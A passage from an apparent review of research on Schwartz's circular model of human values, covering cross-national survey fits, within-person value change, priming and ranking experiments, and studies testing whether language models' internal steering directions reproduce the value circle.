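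Steinmetz and colleagues tested many more samples, using correlations from 88 studies and the European Social Survey, with 251,239 people in total. For each of their eight clusters, they estimated the angles of the ten values and the lowest correlation between opposites. Misfit, measured by RMSEA, is acceptable here if it is below 0.06.

| Main samples in the cluster | Misfit | Lowest correlation between opposites | Match to the theory |
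|---|---|---|---|
| Nordic students | Not available | −1.00 | Good |
| Eastern Europe, European Social Survey | 0.080 | 0.11 | Very bad |
| Culturally mixed | 0.092 | 0.32 | Very bad |
| Latin European and Latin American students | 0.046 | −0.11 | Very good |
| European studies outside the Social Survey | 0.094 | −0.03 | Good |
| German-speaking and Nordic, European Social Survey | 0.057 | −0.20 | Good |
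| Latin European and English-speaking | 0.000 | 0.04 | Good |
| English-speaking and Latin American, older survey | 0.038 | 0.62 | Bad |

In both "very bad" clusters, openness and self-enhancement values bunched together on one side, and conservation and self-transcendence values on the other. In the last cluster, all ten values lay within half of the circle because they all correlated positively. That cluster had an excellent statistical fit, so a good fit to some circle doesn't guarantee a good fit to Schwartz's.

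National culture explains only part of this. Eastern European samples dominate one of the failed clusters, but they also make up about a quarter of a cluster that largely matched the predicted order, the European studies outside the Social Survey.

Some of the differences may come from how researchers processed the ratings. The Nordic student cluster has a correlation of −1 between opposites, and 27 of its 45 correlations are negative, close to the 25 that a perfect circle of ten centred values would have. The program also failed to invert the cluster's correlation matrix. This is a known problem with centred scores, because each can be calculated from the others, and *Factor analysis of ipsative data* warns that ordinary factor analysis can't handle them for this reason. The cluster probably consists largely of centred data. If so, Steinmetz and colleagues' clustering partly separated studies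 that centred their ratings from studies that didn't, and the contrast between −1.00 and 0.62 exaggerates how much people differ.

### Where the growth axis weakens

The squashing of the circle varies with economic development. In 2008, Johnny Fontaine and colleagues published maps of students and teachers in 38 countries. Strack and Dobewall (2012) report in *The Value Structure in Socioeconomically Less Developed European Countries* that the maps departed less from the common structure in more developed countries, with a standardised coefficient of −0.88. Fontaine and colleagues also correlated the average of 11 growth items with the average of 15 self-protection items. The correlation ranged from −0.7 to −0.2 across samples and was more negative in more developed countries. Bilsky, Janik and Schwartz later found a range of −0.7 to −0.4 in Europe, using 5 growth items and 7 self-protection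 items.

All these correlations are negative, so growth and self-protection seem to conflict everywhere, if less strongly in poorer countries. But both studies used centred items, which Strack and Dobewall warn can produce artificial negative correlations. The size of this effect is easy to estimate. If someone averages *a* items and *b* other items from a questionnaire of *n* unrelated, equally variable items, centring alone gives the two averages a correlation of

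$$-\sqrt{\frac{ab}{(n-a)(n-b)}}$$

This baseline is −0.31 for the 55 items that Fontaine and colleagues analysed and −0.40 for the 21 items in the European study. Its exact value depends on how the items correlate, but the weakest correlations in both studies are no stronger than unrelated items would produce, so they don't show that growth and self-protection conflict in those countries.

Strack and Dobewall avoid the problem by analysing raw correlations. In 98 samples from 33 countries in the European Social Survey, they divided the variation in people's answers among three sources: the tendency to agree with everything, the personal–social axis and the growth axis. The growth axis accounted for 22% of the variation in Austria in 2002 but only 2% in Turkey in 2008. In nine samples from Hungary, Romania, Slovakia, Turkey and Ukraine, it accounted for less than 5%, which is about what a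 single item contributes to a 21-item questionnaire. The personal–social axis never fell below 10%. Across countries within the same survey round, the growth axis's share of the variation correlated at 0.76 with development.

Measurement may explain some of this. The more people tended to agree with everything, the smaller the growth axis was (a correlation of −0.71), and this tendency accounted for 32% of the variation in Turkey in 2008. People who give every item a similar rating reveal little about their priorities. But such answers should weaken both axes, and the personal–social axis was almost unrelated to this tendency across all the samples. The growth axis was also weak in some of the groups that answered Schwartz and Cieciuch's newer questionnaire, so better items only partly solve the problem.

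The growth axis may also be small because people in a country largely agree. If almost everyone puts security ahead of self-direction, a survey will find little variation along the axis. This explanation fits Strack and Dobewall's finding that the growth axis was smaller in countries where the average person leaned towards self-protection (a correlation of 0.81). A weak axis could therefore mean that most people face a conflict between the two kinds of values and settle it in the same way, rather than that the values are compatible.

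Rudnev and colleagues confirm the trend with data from three questionnaires. With schooling held constant, the correlations between neighbouring higher-order values tended to move towards zero as national income rose, as they should on a more regular circle. National income alone explained up to 40% of the differences between samples. With income held constant, more schooling unexpectedly went with a more squashed circle. Rudnev and colleagues suggest that schools may teach people to sort values into social and personal ones, but income and schooling are correlated, so their separate effects are hard to estimate. There are also large differences between individual countries that the trend does not explain. For example, openness and self-enhancement correlate negatively in France and strongly positively in Slovakia (Rudnev, 2018, *Relations between values vary with economic development*).

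### Rival maps and where their right angles come from

Other surveys have produced value spaces with separate axes instead of a circle. The choice of items, the level of analysis and the rotation of the axes explain much of the difference.

A perfect circle and a pair of independent axes can describe the same data. On an evenly spaced circle, any two perpendicular axes through the centre are uncorrelated and account for equal variation. One researcher can report openness versus conservation and self-transcendence versus self-enhancement, and another can rotate the axes by 45 degrees and report personal–social and growth–protection. The data give no reason to prefer either pair unless the circle is squashed, in which case the longest direction accounts for the most variation.

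Factor analysis usually finds axes and then rotates them. In the popular varimax rotation, the axes are chosen so that each item scores either high or near zero on them. They are also kept at right angles, which forces the factors to be uncorrelated. Schwartz advises against using factor analysis to look for a circle. As Borg and Bardi report, he attributes the first unrotated factor to scale use and suggests plotting the second factor against the third for a rough picture of the circle.

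A series of Turkish studies shows how much the method matters. Factor analysis had divided people's goals at work into 12 orthogonal factors and their ideas of achievement into 11. In *Integrating Turkish Work and Achievement Goals With Schwartz's Human Values*, Tevrüz, Turgut and Çinko (2015) wrote 23 items based on these factors, gave them to 593 students and analysed the answers with multidimensional scaling. The items spread around a circle with four regions that resembled Schwartz's higher-order values. Factor analysis produced the earlier right angles, and scaling may have helped to produce the circle.

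The best-known version of the World Values Survey's cultural map (the Inglehart–Welzel map) comes from a factor analysis of ten items averaged within each country, with varimax rotation. The items, the averaging and the rotation all differ from Schwartz's method. Some of the items, such as happiness and trust in other people, aren't values in his sense. The rotation makes the axes uncorrelated. Averaging by country matters because two values can be related one way across countries and the opposite way among people within each country. Suppose three people in one country rate tradition and benevolence (1, 4), (2, 5) and (3, 6), and three in another rate them (4, 1), (5, 2) and (6, 3). Within each country the two values rise together, but the country with the higher average for tradition has the lower average for benevolence. Tevrüz and colleagues note that Schwartz himself uses different dimensions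 to compare countries. The map therefore can't refute a circle found among individuals, and the right angle between its axes doesn't show how values relate within a person's priorities.

Valdiney Gouveia's functional theory is a closer rival because it also describes individuals. It sorts values by the goals they guide (personal, central or social) and by the needs they express (survival or growth). This gives a grid of six groups, with central values, such as health and knowledge, between the personal and social ones. Gouveia treats values as more or less congruent rather than opposed.

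But a grid of three columns and two rows has no interior cell, so its six cells already form a ring. Starting from excitement, the order is knowledge, close relationships, tradition, stability and power, which is roughly Schwartz's order. The theories differ more in the distances. In the grid, the two central groups, knowledge and stability, are close to each other, while on a regular circle they are as far apart as any other opposites. Rudnev, Magun and Schwartz treat Gouveia's two dimensions as roughly parallel to the diagonals of Schwartz's circle. They cite a study of Brazilian physicians, co-written by Gouveia, in which the personal–social dimension was more stable than the other. So Gouveia's rival theory and its questionnaire lead to the same squashed shape.

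Word-based studies take their items from a language's vocabulary instead of a theory. Researchers in Estonia and Austria collected words for values and asked people to rate them. This reduces the risk that Schwartz's theory shaped the choice of items, though if a language has many words for one kind of value, that kind will get more weight in the analysis. In 2016, Borg, Dobewall and Aavik found that word-based surveys have a structure comparable to Schwartz's. This is some of the best evidence that the circle is not just a product of his items, although the comparison again relied on scaling methods.

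Moral Foundations Theory covers a smaller area. Researchers often combine its five original foundations into two groups. Care and fairness resemble self-transcendence in content, while loyalty, authority and purity resemble conservation. These are neighbouring quarters of Schwartz's circle, with their centres 90 degrees apart, so they would be uncorrelated after centring even if the circle were perfect. Two nearly independent groups of moral concerns are therefore compatible with a circle of values. A questionnaire about morality also leaves out most of the opposing values, such as power and excitement, so it can't show whether the other half of the circle exists.

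### How much of the circle survives

The opposition between openness and conservation is the most secure part of the circle. Their centred correlation was between −0.45 and −0.86 in all 376 of Rudnev and colleagues' samples, always below the −0.33 expected of unrelated values. Self-transcendence and self-enhancement are also opposed on average, but their weakest correlation was −0.26, so the opposition may be absent in a few samples. Correlations between neighbouring values vary much more. They ranged from −0.36 to 0.60 for openness and self-enhancement, and from −0.45 to 0.55 for conservation and self-transcendence.

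A model builder can allow for some of this variation by replacing the circle with an ellipse, which takes only one more number. If θ is a value's angle from the personal–social axis, the covariance between two centred values is

$$c_{ij} = a\cos\theta_i\cos\theta_j + b\sin\theta_i\sin\theta_j$$

where *a* is the variance along that axis and *b* the variance along the growth axis. With *a* = *b* this is a circle, and with *b* = 0 it is a line. In Bilsky and Janik's layout, self-direction and universalism are neighbours 40 degrees apart, at 110 and 70 degrees. On a circle they would correlate at 0.77. In Turkey in 2008, Strack and Dobewall's estimates put *b* at a fifth of *a*, which lowers the correlation to 0.20. A system that assumed a circle there would be far too confident that a user who prizes independence also cares about the welfare of strangers.

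## Do differences between people show conflict within one person?

Almost all the correlations behind the circle compare people with one another. For example, people who care more than others about openness tend to care less than others about conservation. But a developer who steers a model needs to know how changing one value affects another in the same model (cross-value transfer), and a person who has to choose between two values faces a conflict within one mind. Survey correlations alone can't settle such questions, because differences between people and changes within a person can follow opposite patterns.

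### Opposite patterns in the same ratings

Suppose two groups of three people rate tradition and stimulation in January and again in June. Each cell gives tradition first.

| Person | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Dina (group 1) | 6, 2 | 7, 3 |
| Emil (group 1) | 4, 4 | 5, 5 |
| Farah (group 1) | 2, 6 | 3, 7 |
| Goran (group 2) | 2, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Hana (group 2) | 4, 4 | 5, 3 |
| Ivan (group 2) | 6, 6 | 7, 5 |

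In group 1, tradition and stimulation correlate at −1 across people in both months. But everyone in the group comes to care more about both values, perhaps because all three have retired and have time for old customs and new places. In group 2, the correlation is +1 because some people care more about everything than others do, yet each person gains a point on tradition and loses one on stimulation. Someone who saw only one month's survey would wrongly conclude that the values compete in group 1 and support each other in group 2.

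Centring doesn't solve the problem. If we subtract the average of Dina's two ratings in each month, she scores 2 and −2 both times, so the scores no longer show that both values rose.

### Does one person's profile fit the circle?

Researchers can get closer to the individual by testing whether each person's own priorities follow the circle. *Mapping the Structure of Human Values through Conceptual Representations* (Coelho, Hanel and colleagues, 2018) cites a 2017 study by Borg, Bardi and Schwartz that found this in Britain, the United States and Iran. The study used unfolding, which places people and values on the same map. Someone near stimulation should rate self-direction and hedonism fairly high, and conformity and tradition low. Unfolding doesn't assume a circle, but one appeared in all five samples, with the values mostly in the predicted order, and the map described most individuals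 well.

Individual ratings that fit an unfolding map are stronger evidence than a map of correlations. In 2016, Borg, Dobewall and Aavik showed that if everyone's ratings fit an unfolding map, the correlations across people will form a matching map, but that correlations can form such a map even when individual ratings don't fit it. Still, a profile describes a person at one moment, so Dina, Emil and Farah could each fit an unfolding map perfectly in both January and June, even though their two values rose together.

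Schwartz's theory also predicts that a person whose value profile doesn't fit the usual structure will feel conflicted and eventually adjust their values. In *Value Incoherence Precedes Value Change*, Daniel, Bardi and colleagues tested this with 7,126 children and adolescents from seven cultures, who reported their values between two and six times. They measured how well each participant's profile matched the usual structure and found that incoherence came before change. Careless answers could explain part of this result, since they make a profile look incoherent and also differ from one survey to the next.

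### Opposites are easier to choose between

Response times offer evidence that depends less on what people say about themselves. Pakizeh, Gebauer and Maio (2007), in *Basic Human Values: Inter-value Structure in Memory*, had 44 students rate the importance of values presented in successive pairs. The students rated the second value faster if it was close to the first on the circle or opposite it than if it lay in between. This suggests that people link a value in memory with its opposite as well as with similar values, much as they link "hot" with both "cold" and "warm".

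In another experiment, 52 students picked the more important value in each pair. They chose fastest when the values were opposed and slowest when they were similar. If opposing values caused a struggle, choosing between them should have been slow. It was fast probably because most people have already settled which of two opposing values matters more to them, whereas they care about similar values about equally.

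In a final experiment, 48 students also judged how closely the two words in each pair were related in meaning. Related meanings sped up the ratings, but the effect of the circle remained after Pakizeh and colleagues controlled for this. But all the participants saw much the same 20 or so pairs, so a few unusual words could have shaped the result.

In the same data, the circle predicts little about one person's ratings of two particular values. The distance between two values on the circle correlated at 0.14 and 0.07 with the difference in importance that people gave them, so it explains at most 2% of the variation. Ratings of single words on a four-point scale are noisy, but a model builder who infers one such rating from another will still often be wrong.

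### Changing one value on purpose

An experiment can try to change one value and measure the others, as steering does in a model. In *Changing, Priming, and Acting on Values*, Maio, Pakizeh and colleagues (2009) asked 175 students at Cardiff University to rank 16 values. They then showed most of the students an invented ranking, presented as the average for their university, with the four values from one higher-order group at the top. These students read an explanation of why their peers cared about those values and wrote their own. Finally, the students ranked 16 different values, so that the second ranking could only detect changes that spread beyond the words in the message.

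The table shows how many places each group of values rose or fell on average.

| Values promoted | Self-transcendence | Self-enhancement | Openness | Conservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | −0.06 | −0.25 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Self-transcendence | 2.34 | −2.60 | −0.13 | 0.38 |
| Self-enhancement | −2.49 | 2.33 | 0.12 | −0.31 |
| Openness | −0.30 | −0.49 | 2.40 | −1.76 |
| Conservation | 0.21 | −0.59 | −2.17 | 2.74 |

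When self-transcendence was promoted in the ranking, almost all of the resulting loss fell on self-enhancement. Some values have to move down when others move up, but an even spread would have lowered self-enhancement and each of the other groups by about 0.8 places. The invented ranking doesn't explain the result either, because it put the opposing values and the unrelated ones at about the same level.

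The effects in this experiment form a rounder circle than the survey correlations do. In the correlations from 104 countries, openness is closer to self-enhancement than to self-transcendence. In the experiment, promoting either self-enhancement or self-transcendence left openness almost unchanged, as expected if both are at right angles to it.

This is the best evidence that changing one value also changes its opposite within a person. Its main weakness is that the students ranked the second list minutes after reading what their peers supposedly valued. Some may have guessed which other values were supposed to go with those and ranked the second list accordingly. Maio and colleagues excluded the nine students who said they were suspicious, but people can follow a hint without suspecting anything. Rankings also can't show whether the students cared less about wealth or just more about honesty.

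### Priming and behaviour

The other four experiments tested whether such effects extend to behaviour. They used priming, which is exposing people to words in an apparently unrelated task to make the ideas more active in their minds. Students unscrambled sentences or memorised lists that contained value words, while a control group saw neutral words, such as words for furniture.

In one experiment, 58 students worked with a leaky pen and sticky crayons next to a supply of wipes. Those who had read security words such as "clean" and "social order" cleaned up earliest, and those who had read self-direction words cleaned up latest. In another, 60 students took a quiz and could ask for the answers they didn't know. They asked for 46% of them after self-direction words, 36% after neutral words and 24% after security words. In a third experiment, with 116 students, tradition words made people less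 inclined to deny faults and stimulation words made them more inclined to. Neither set of words affected how highly they rated their good qualities.

The last experiment measured two behaviours in each of 107 students. They had five minutes to find words in a grid, and then a researcher asked them to volunteer for unpaid studies. The scores below are in standard deviations from the overall average.

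| Words read | Success at the puzzle | Time volunteered |
|---|---|---|
| Achievement | 0.71 | −0.73 |
| Neutral | −0.17 | −0.13 |
| Benevolence | −0.54 | 0.85 |

Students finished the puzzle before they were asked for help, so it didn't take time away from volunteering. If the result is real, thinking about achievement made students less helpful even though they didn't have to choose between achieving and helping.

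The crucial comparison is between people who read words for the opposing value and people who read neutral words. The four experiments contain five such comparisons, counting only negative traits in the experiment about faults. Two were significant at the usual threshold (p < 0.05), and the other three had p-values of 0.07 or 0.08. None of the priming experiments included values next to the primed one or at right angles to it, so they test whether opposites inhibit each other but not whether effects change gradually around a circle.

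Priming research has also had serious replication problems. In 1996, John Bargh and colleagues reported that students walked more slowly after unscrambling sentences with words about old age. When Stéphane Doyen and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2012 with automatic timing, they found no such effect. In their second experiment, the effect appeared only when the experimenters expected slow walking. Maio and colleagues don't report whether the researcher who asked for volunteers knew which words each student had read, so the researcher's expectations could have influenced that result too.

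The size of the effects is another reason for caution. Priming words typically shift behaviour by about a third of a standard deviation, but here achievement and benevolence words each raised the matching behaviour by about a full standard deviation. The quiz experiment partly supports the leaky-pen experiment, because it primes the same two values with a different task. But it also measures a different behaviour, so it isn't a direct replication. The invented-rankings experiment doesn't rely on priming, so these doubts affect it much less.

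### Do values change together over time?

Unlike a laboratory experiment, which targets one value at a time, a year of ordinary life may affect many. In *The Structure of Intra-Individual Value Change*, Bardi, Lee and colleagues (2009) measured people's values twice and subtracted the earlier scores from the later ones. They then mapped these changes the way other researchers map the ratings themselves. They made one map without constraints and another that kept the four higher-order values in separate regions. The table compares the two maps' misfit (stress), for which 0.10 is good and 0.20 is fair.

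| Participants | Time between surveys | Misfit, free map | Misfit, map with four regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 811 pupils, mostly in Germany | 9 months | 0.068 | 0.074 |
| 129 British students | 1 year | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| 119 British students | 3 months | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| 135 Australian adults | 2 years | 0.09 | 0.12 |

Using the four regions reduced accuracy only slightly, except in the three-month study, where changes in stimulation and hedonism correlated at −0.26 although the two values are neighbours. In three of the studies, universalism and benevolence swapped places. People who came to care more about strangers and nature tended to care less about self-direction, which should be next to universalism, on the opposite side from benevolence. Bardi and colleagues suggest that people who take up such causes notice the personal sacrifices first.

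These results avoid one major problem with ordinary surveys, because subtracting the earlier score cancels any lasting difference between people. But they still compare people by how much they changed. In the first invented group, everyone changed by the same amount, so a map of changes could not show that the values rose together. Three of the four studies also centred the ratings, which makes even unrelated changes correlate negatively. The evidence for the circle is therefore again the order of the values, not the negative signs.

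The pattern is also loose. Two dimensions captured 33% to 36% of the variation in people's changes. About two-thirds therefore lies outside the plane of the circle, though some of it is random error, which is larger in a difference between two scores than in either score. Even if changes in two opposing values had a real correlation of −0.3 and were normally distributed around zero, about 40% of people would still move up on both values or down on both.

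People often don't expect their own values to conflict. In *Perceptions of values over time and why they matter*, Foad, Maio and Hanel (2021) asked 934 people in four studies how important various values had been to them, were now and would be in future. Participants under 35 generally expected both self-transcendence and self-enhancement to become more important to them, while older participants generally expected self-enhancement to decline.

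Foad and colleagues contrast this with the opposing changes that Bardi and colleagues observed, but the two findings are compatible, because the averages for both values can rise even if the people who gain most on one gain least on the other. Young people may also be wrong about their future, and the older participants' answers are consistent with having learned this from experience.

### A circle of meanings

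People's ratings might form the circle because they understand what the words mean, whatever they care about. Someone who has just rated "obedient" highly may rate "independent" lower to sound consistent. To find out what people think the words mean, Coelho and colleagues asked 1,086 people in Britain and Brazil how similar different values are, rather than how important. They made maps from the answers, then rotated and rescaled each one to match Schwartz's circle as closely as possible. A perfect match would score 1, but the scoring placed all the terms for a higher-order value at one point, so even a good map would score below 1.

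| Task | Participants | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Rate the similarity of 16 terms in pairs | 109 | 0.86 |
| Rate the similarity of the ten basic values in pairs | 111 in Britain, 69 in Brazil | 0.89, 0.92 |
| Compare 57 terms with the ten basic values | 156 | 0.80 |
| Compare 57 terms with the four higher-order values | 107 | 0.68 |
| Place 57 terms on Schwartz's two dimensions | 167 in Britain, 86 in Brazil | 0.73, 0.72 |
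| Sort 57 terms into piles | 129 | 0.49 |
| Arrange 57 terms on a screen | 152 | 0.71 |

Several of these tasks gave participants Schwartz's own categories, which makes a match more likely. In the other three, people only compared the terms with one another, and the scores were 0.86, 0.49 and 0.71.

Sorting the terms into piles gave the lowest score. Openness mixed with self-enhancement, and conservation with self-transcendence, which left a single axis from personal to social values. The same axis holds up best in surveys from poorer countries. Coelho and colleagues suggest that the sorting method is partly responsible for the result, since some people make only a few large piles and lose the finer distinctions.

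Other departures involved particular values. When people compared the ten basic values, security ended up next to power. When British participants placed terms on the two dimensions, they put wisdom, inner harmony and mature love on the self-enhancement side, though Schwartz counts them as self-transcendence. These terms can describe something good for oneself as easily as something good for others.

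In the screen task, 59% of participants made a map that matched the circle better than chance, and the maps of more educated people tended to match it more closely. The same people rated how important the values were to them. The map from those ratings matched the map of meanings at 0.74.

A system could learn much of the circle of values from the meanings of words without having any motives that conflict. Meaning probably doesn't explain everything in people, since Pakizeh and colleagues found that the circle had an effect beyond that of meaning. But they controlled for meaning with a single rating for each pair of words, and an imprecise measure would not remove all of meaning's influence.

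### From values to choices

A conflict between two values in someone's mind may not show in their behaviour. In 2003, Bardi and Schwartz found that stimulation and tradition were strongly related to the behaviours that express them, while security, conformity, achievement and benevolence were only weakly related to theirs. They suggested that social norms explain the difference. If nearly everyone helps a colleague who asks, we learn little from helping about who values benevolence.

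Foad and colleagues asked 520 people about 16 everyday behaviours, such as supporting charities and trying new foods. People's values generally correlated strongly with the behaviours they reported. The correlations were somewhat weaker after centring, so a tendency to give high ratings to everything probably contributed. People's expected future values also helped predict what they intended to do, even with their present values held constant. The standardised coefficient was 0.59 for self-enhancement and 0.19 to 0.28 for the other three higher-order values. People reported their intentions in the same survey as their values, so these results are weak evidence of how they would act.

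The evidence supports using the circle to infer how values tend to change together. If someone comes to care more about conservation, openness will probably become less important to them relative to their other values. The experiment with invented rankings supports this most directly, and the studies of change over time suggest that it also happens outside the laboratory. The inference is safer for the four higher-order values than for the ten basic ones, and for groups than for any one person.

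Differences between people don't show whether two values clash in a particular choice, because that depends on the options. Bardi and colleagues describe an employee whose boss asks for something objectionable. The employee can serve conformity by complying or self-direction by refusing, but can't do both. But a student whose teacher tells her to choose her own essay topic can obey and think for herself at the same time. Coelho and colleagues note that family doctors presumably need both achievement and benevolence to succeed, although these values are opposites on the circle.

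Neighbouring values can conflict too. A scientist who is offered a job as head of department may have to choose between research success and authority, and therefore between achievement and power. Her choice may even be harder than one between opposing values, as it was for the students who took longest to choose between similar values.

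## What structure do language models already have?

A language model could have learned the circle from the meanings of value words in its training text. It could also represent each value separately, or relate values in a way that no survey has found. Researchers have investigated this by studying directions inside models and the rankings that models produce when asked.

### Twenty directions and a predicted pattern

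Abootorabi and colleagues ran the most direct test. They took Schwartz's 19 refined values and added a twentieth, objectivity (the pursuit of truth and rationality), which earlier work on value detection had placed between tolerance and freedom of thought. For each value, they built items made up of a question, an answer that expresses the value and one that is neutral about it. Almost 97% of the 26,428 items come from Touché23-ValueEval, a collection of arguments that crowdworkers labelled with the values behind them. For example, an argument for banning whaling because it harms the oceans would become a question about banning whaling, and the answer expressing concern for nature would cite that harm. A language model then wrote the neutral answer. A manual check found 89 of 100 such answers valid.

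The researchers compared several ways of turning 200 items per value into a direction. The simplest, contrastive activation addition, averages the difference in activations between the two answers in each pair. Sparse activation steering makes the same comparison after a sparse autoencoder has split the activations into many features, and drops the features that both kinds of answer share. Two other methods also start from the contrast between the answers, but they rotate the activations or move them along a curve instead of adding a fixed vector. The remaining three optimise a vector to make the model favour the answer that expresses the value.

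Each method yields 20 vectors, which form 190 pairs. After centring the vectors, Abootorabi and colleagues compared the cosine of each pair with the one that their evenly spaced circle predicts, $\cos(18^\circ \times k)$, where *k* is the number of steps between the two values by the shorter way round. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 if both sets of cosines rank the pairs in the same order and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. If the model represented values independently, the centred cosines would all be close to −0.05, the value that centring produces for 20 unrelated vectors, and any remaining variation would be unrelated to the circle.

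| Source of the directions | Qwen3.5-9B, base | Qwen3.5-9B, instruction-tuned | Llama-3.1-8B, base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse activation steering | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Contrastive activation addition | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Rotation | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| Movement along a curve | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| Raw activations | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Three methods optimised on behaviour | 0.03 to 0.12 | −0.06 to 0.06 | −0.05 to 0.11 |

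The raw activations are averages over the answers that express a value, with no neutral answer subtracted. They already fit the circle a little in the base models, which have learned only to predict text. Subtracting the neutral answers brings out more of the pattern. None of the vectors optimised on behaviour fit the circle significantly, although in Qwen they steered the model towards the intended value almost as well as the others. Abootorabi and colleagues attribute this to the optimisation, which rewards any direction that changes the answer, whether or not the model uses that direction to represent the value.

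The explanation is plausible, but the two kinds of method steer equally well only in Qwen. In Llama, three of the four methods based on contrasts raised the share of value-aligned answers by about 18 to 20 percentage points, compared with 6 to 7.5 for the methods optimised on behaviour. Some of the behaviour-optimised vectors may fit the circle badly because they are poor vectors.

### Larger models, newer models and assistants

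With contrastive activation addition, the fit improves with model size within a family. It rises from 0.25 to 0.46 as Qwen3.5 grows from 0.8 to 9 billion parameters, and from 0.13 to 0.41 as Gemma 3 grows from 1 to 12 billion. With the raw activations of Qwen3.5, the fit stays between 0.16 and 0.22, without a similar trend.

Comparisons between families are less reliable. Among models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, Abootorabi and colleagues report scores of 0.20 for Falcon, 0.32 for Mistral, 0.37 for Llama 3.1 and 0.46 for Qwen3.5, and conclude that newer families organise values more faithfully. But their comparison of methods gives 0.50 for the same Llama model with the same method, which would put it ahead of Qwen. They don't explain the discrepancy, which is as large as most of the gaps between families. General ability doesn't guarantee a good fit either, since Gemma-4-31B scored 0.38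 and the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B scored 0.41.

Instruction tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, weakened the fit for every method based on contrasts. This agrees with what Biedma and colleagues inferred from the words that models choose for their own values. It matters because most people use assistants, and a developer who found the circle in a base model could not assume that the finished assistant still has it. However, the comparison covers only one pair of models.

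### How much of a circle is 0.51?

An evenly spaced circle accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the cosines from the best method. A cruder pattern could also produce the same score. If the 20 vectors formed two tight, opposed clusters of ten neighbouring values each, with no order inside either cluster, their rank correlation with the circle would be 0.55. So the result is stronger evidence against independence than for a circle. It could reflect a single axis, such as the one from personal to social values that dominates many surveys, or a squashed circle with a lot of noise.

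Measures of human values can fit the circle about as loosely. *Value Faces* (2026) rated the values that people displayed in conversations and correlated the ratings. The correlations fell from 0.26 for adjacent values to −0.17 for opposite ones, and their rank correlation with distance around the circle was −0.54. A score of 0.5 is therefore not evidence that a model's values are less circular than people's, at least when researchers infer the human values from text.

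The published p-values, which go down to about 10⁻¹³, greatly exaggerate the certainty. They are calculated as if the 190 pairs were independent, but all the pairs come from 20 vectors, and one badly measured vector distorts 19 cosines. A better test would shuffle the names of the values many times and count how often a random order fits as well. *Beyond Independent Labels* (2026), which uses the circle to detect values in text, includes a similar control, a circle with the same spacing but a random order. By a rough calculation, even vectors that formed a perfect circle in the wrong order would reach 0.5 in fewer than one shuffle in a thousand, so the fit is probably real.

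Part of the misfit may come from the even spacing, which Schwartz's theory doesn't require. Some error in the angles won't change a rank correlation, but uneven gaps can change which of two pairs of values is further apart. Comparing the vectors with the pooled map from 49 cultural groups would distinguish a wrong order from wrong spacing.

The labels on the arguments are a more serious concern. The 9,324 arguments in the Touché collection supplied 25,517 items, so each argument was used for between two and three values on average. If crowdworkers often gave the same argument two neighbouring labels, such as personal and societal security, the vectors for those values would be similar partly because they came from some of the same texts, and the circle would reflect the labelling as much as the model.

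Abootorabi and colleagues tested this by choosing items with a single label where they could, so about half of the items had only one. They also repeated the analysis with new items and with paraphrases of the old ones.

| Items | Qwen, sparse steering | Qwen, contrastive addition | Qwen, raw activations | Llama, contrastive addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
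| New | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.21 | 0.53 |
| Paraphrased | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.49 |
| Single label where possible | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.43 |

Neither the choice of items nor their wording explains the pattern. Overlapping labels may explain some of it, since the fit in Qwen fell by about a third or more when fewer labels overlapped, and half of the items in that test could still have several labels. Abootorabi and colleagues note that the fit of the raw activations also fell, and attribute the drop to a different mix of items. But overlapping labels would inflate the fit of raw activations too, so they could still be the cause. An experiment with only single-label arguments would settle the question, but some values currently have too few of them.

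The team also tried a different theory of morality, the revised Moral Foundations Theory, with 1,200 items that had one label each. This theory puts care and equality in one group and proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity in another. The cosines from the best methods were about 0.1 higher within the groups than between them. The labels can't have caused this difference, but it is small, and a split into two groups isn't evidence of a circle.

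### Similar directions for opposed values

In *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) found a less human-like arrangement of values in an older assistant. They introduced a steering method, ConVA, and used it to find directions for Schwartz's ten original values. GPT-4o wrote 100 short texts in which someone acts on a value, then rewrote each so that the person does the opposite in the same setting. Without matched settings, the texts about security were full of words such as "digital" and "financial", so the direction would have captured those topics as well as the value.

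Jin and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate the two sets of texts by their activations. The value's vector is the direction at right angles to the classifier's flat boundary, scaled to length 1. In layer 15 of Llama-2-7b-chat, values from the same higher-order group had similar vectors, as did the five values that Schwartz associates with growth. But some opposed values, including security and self-direction, also had similar vectors. Jin and colleagues concluded that models don't replicate the human value system and that some of their understandings of values conflict.

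Their procedure includes no centring, which could account for the similarity. Suppose all ten vectors share a component that makes up a fraction *c* of their squared length, and the rest of each vector, *u*, is at right angles to it. Then

$$\cos(v_i, v_j) = c + (1-c)\cos(u_i, u_j)$$

If *c* = 0.5, two values whose own parts are clearly opposed (cosine −0.6) would have an overall cosine of 0.2. A shared component is likely because the prompts asked for positive texts that promote and embody a value, and negative texts that express opposition and resistance to it. A direction from resistance to endorsement would therefore help the classifier with every value.

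The same problem appears in a simpler setting, text embeddings, which are vectors that represent a text's meaning. In *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items*, Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2025) embedded the 57 items of Schwartz's newer questionnaire. The raw embeddings lacked the negative correlations between opposed values, because all the items are similar in style and grammar. After they subtracted the average embedding from each item, the negative correlations appeared, and the similarities between the 19 values explained 55% of the variation in the human data. The resulting map of values also resembled the one from 49 cultural groups. The embeddings don't record how anyone ranks the values, so this is further evidence that the meaning of the items is enough to produce much of the circle.

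Centring the vectors, by subtracting the average of all ten, might still leave security and self-direction closer than most neighbouring values. If all the vectors share a component equally, it raises every cosine without changing the order of the pairs. That could explain why opposed values have a positive cosine, but not why an opposed pair would be closer than most neighbours. The negative texts make such a result harder to dismiss. Unlike the neutral texts of Abootorabi and colleagues, they express the opposite of each value, so they should push the vectors for security and self-direction further apart. The negative texts for security, for example, often contained words such as "freely" and "unpredictability". Jin and colleagues have published their data and code, so anyone could centre the vectors and check whether the two values are still unusually close.

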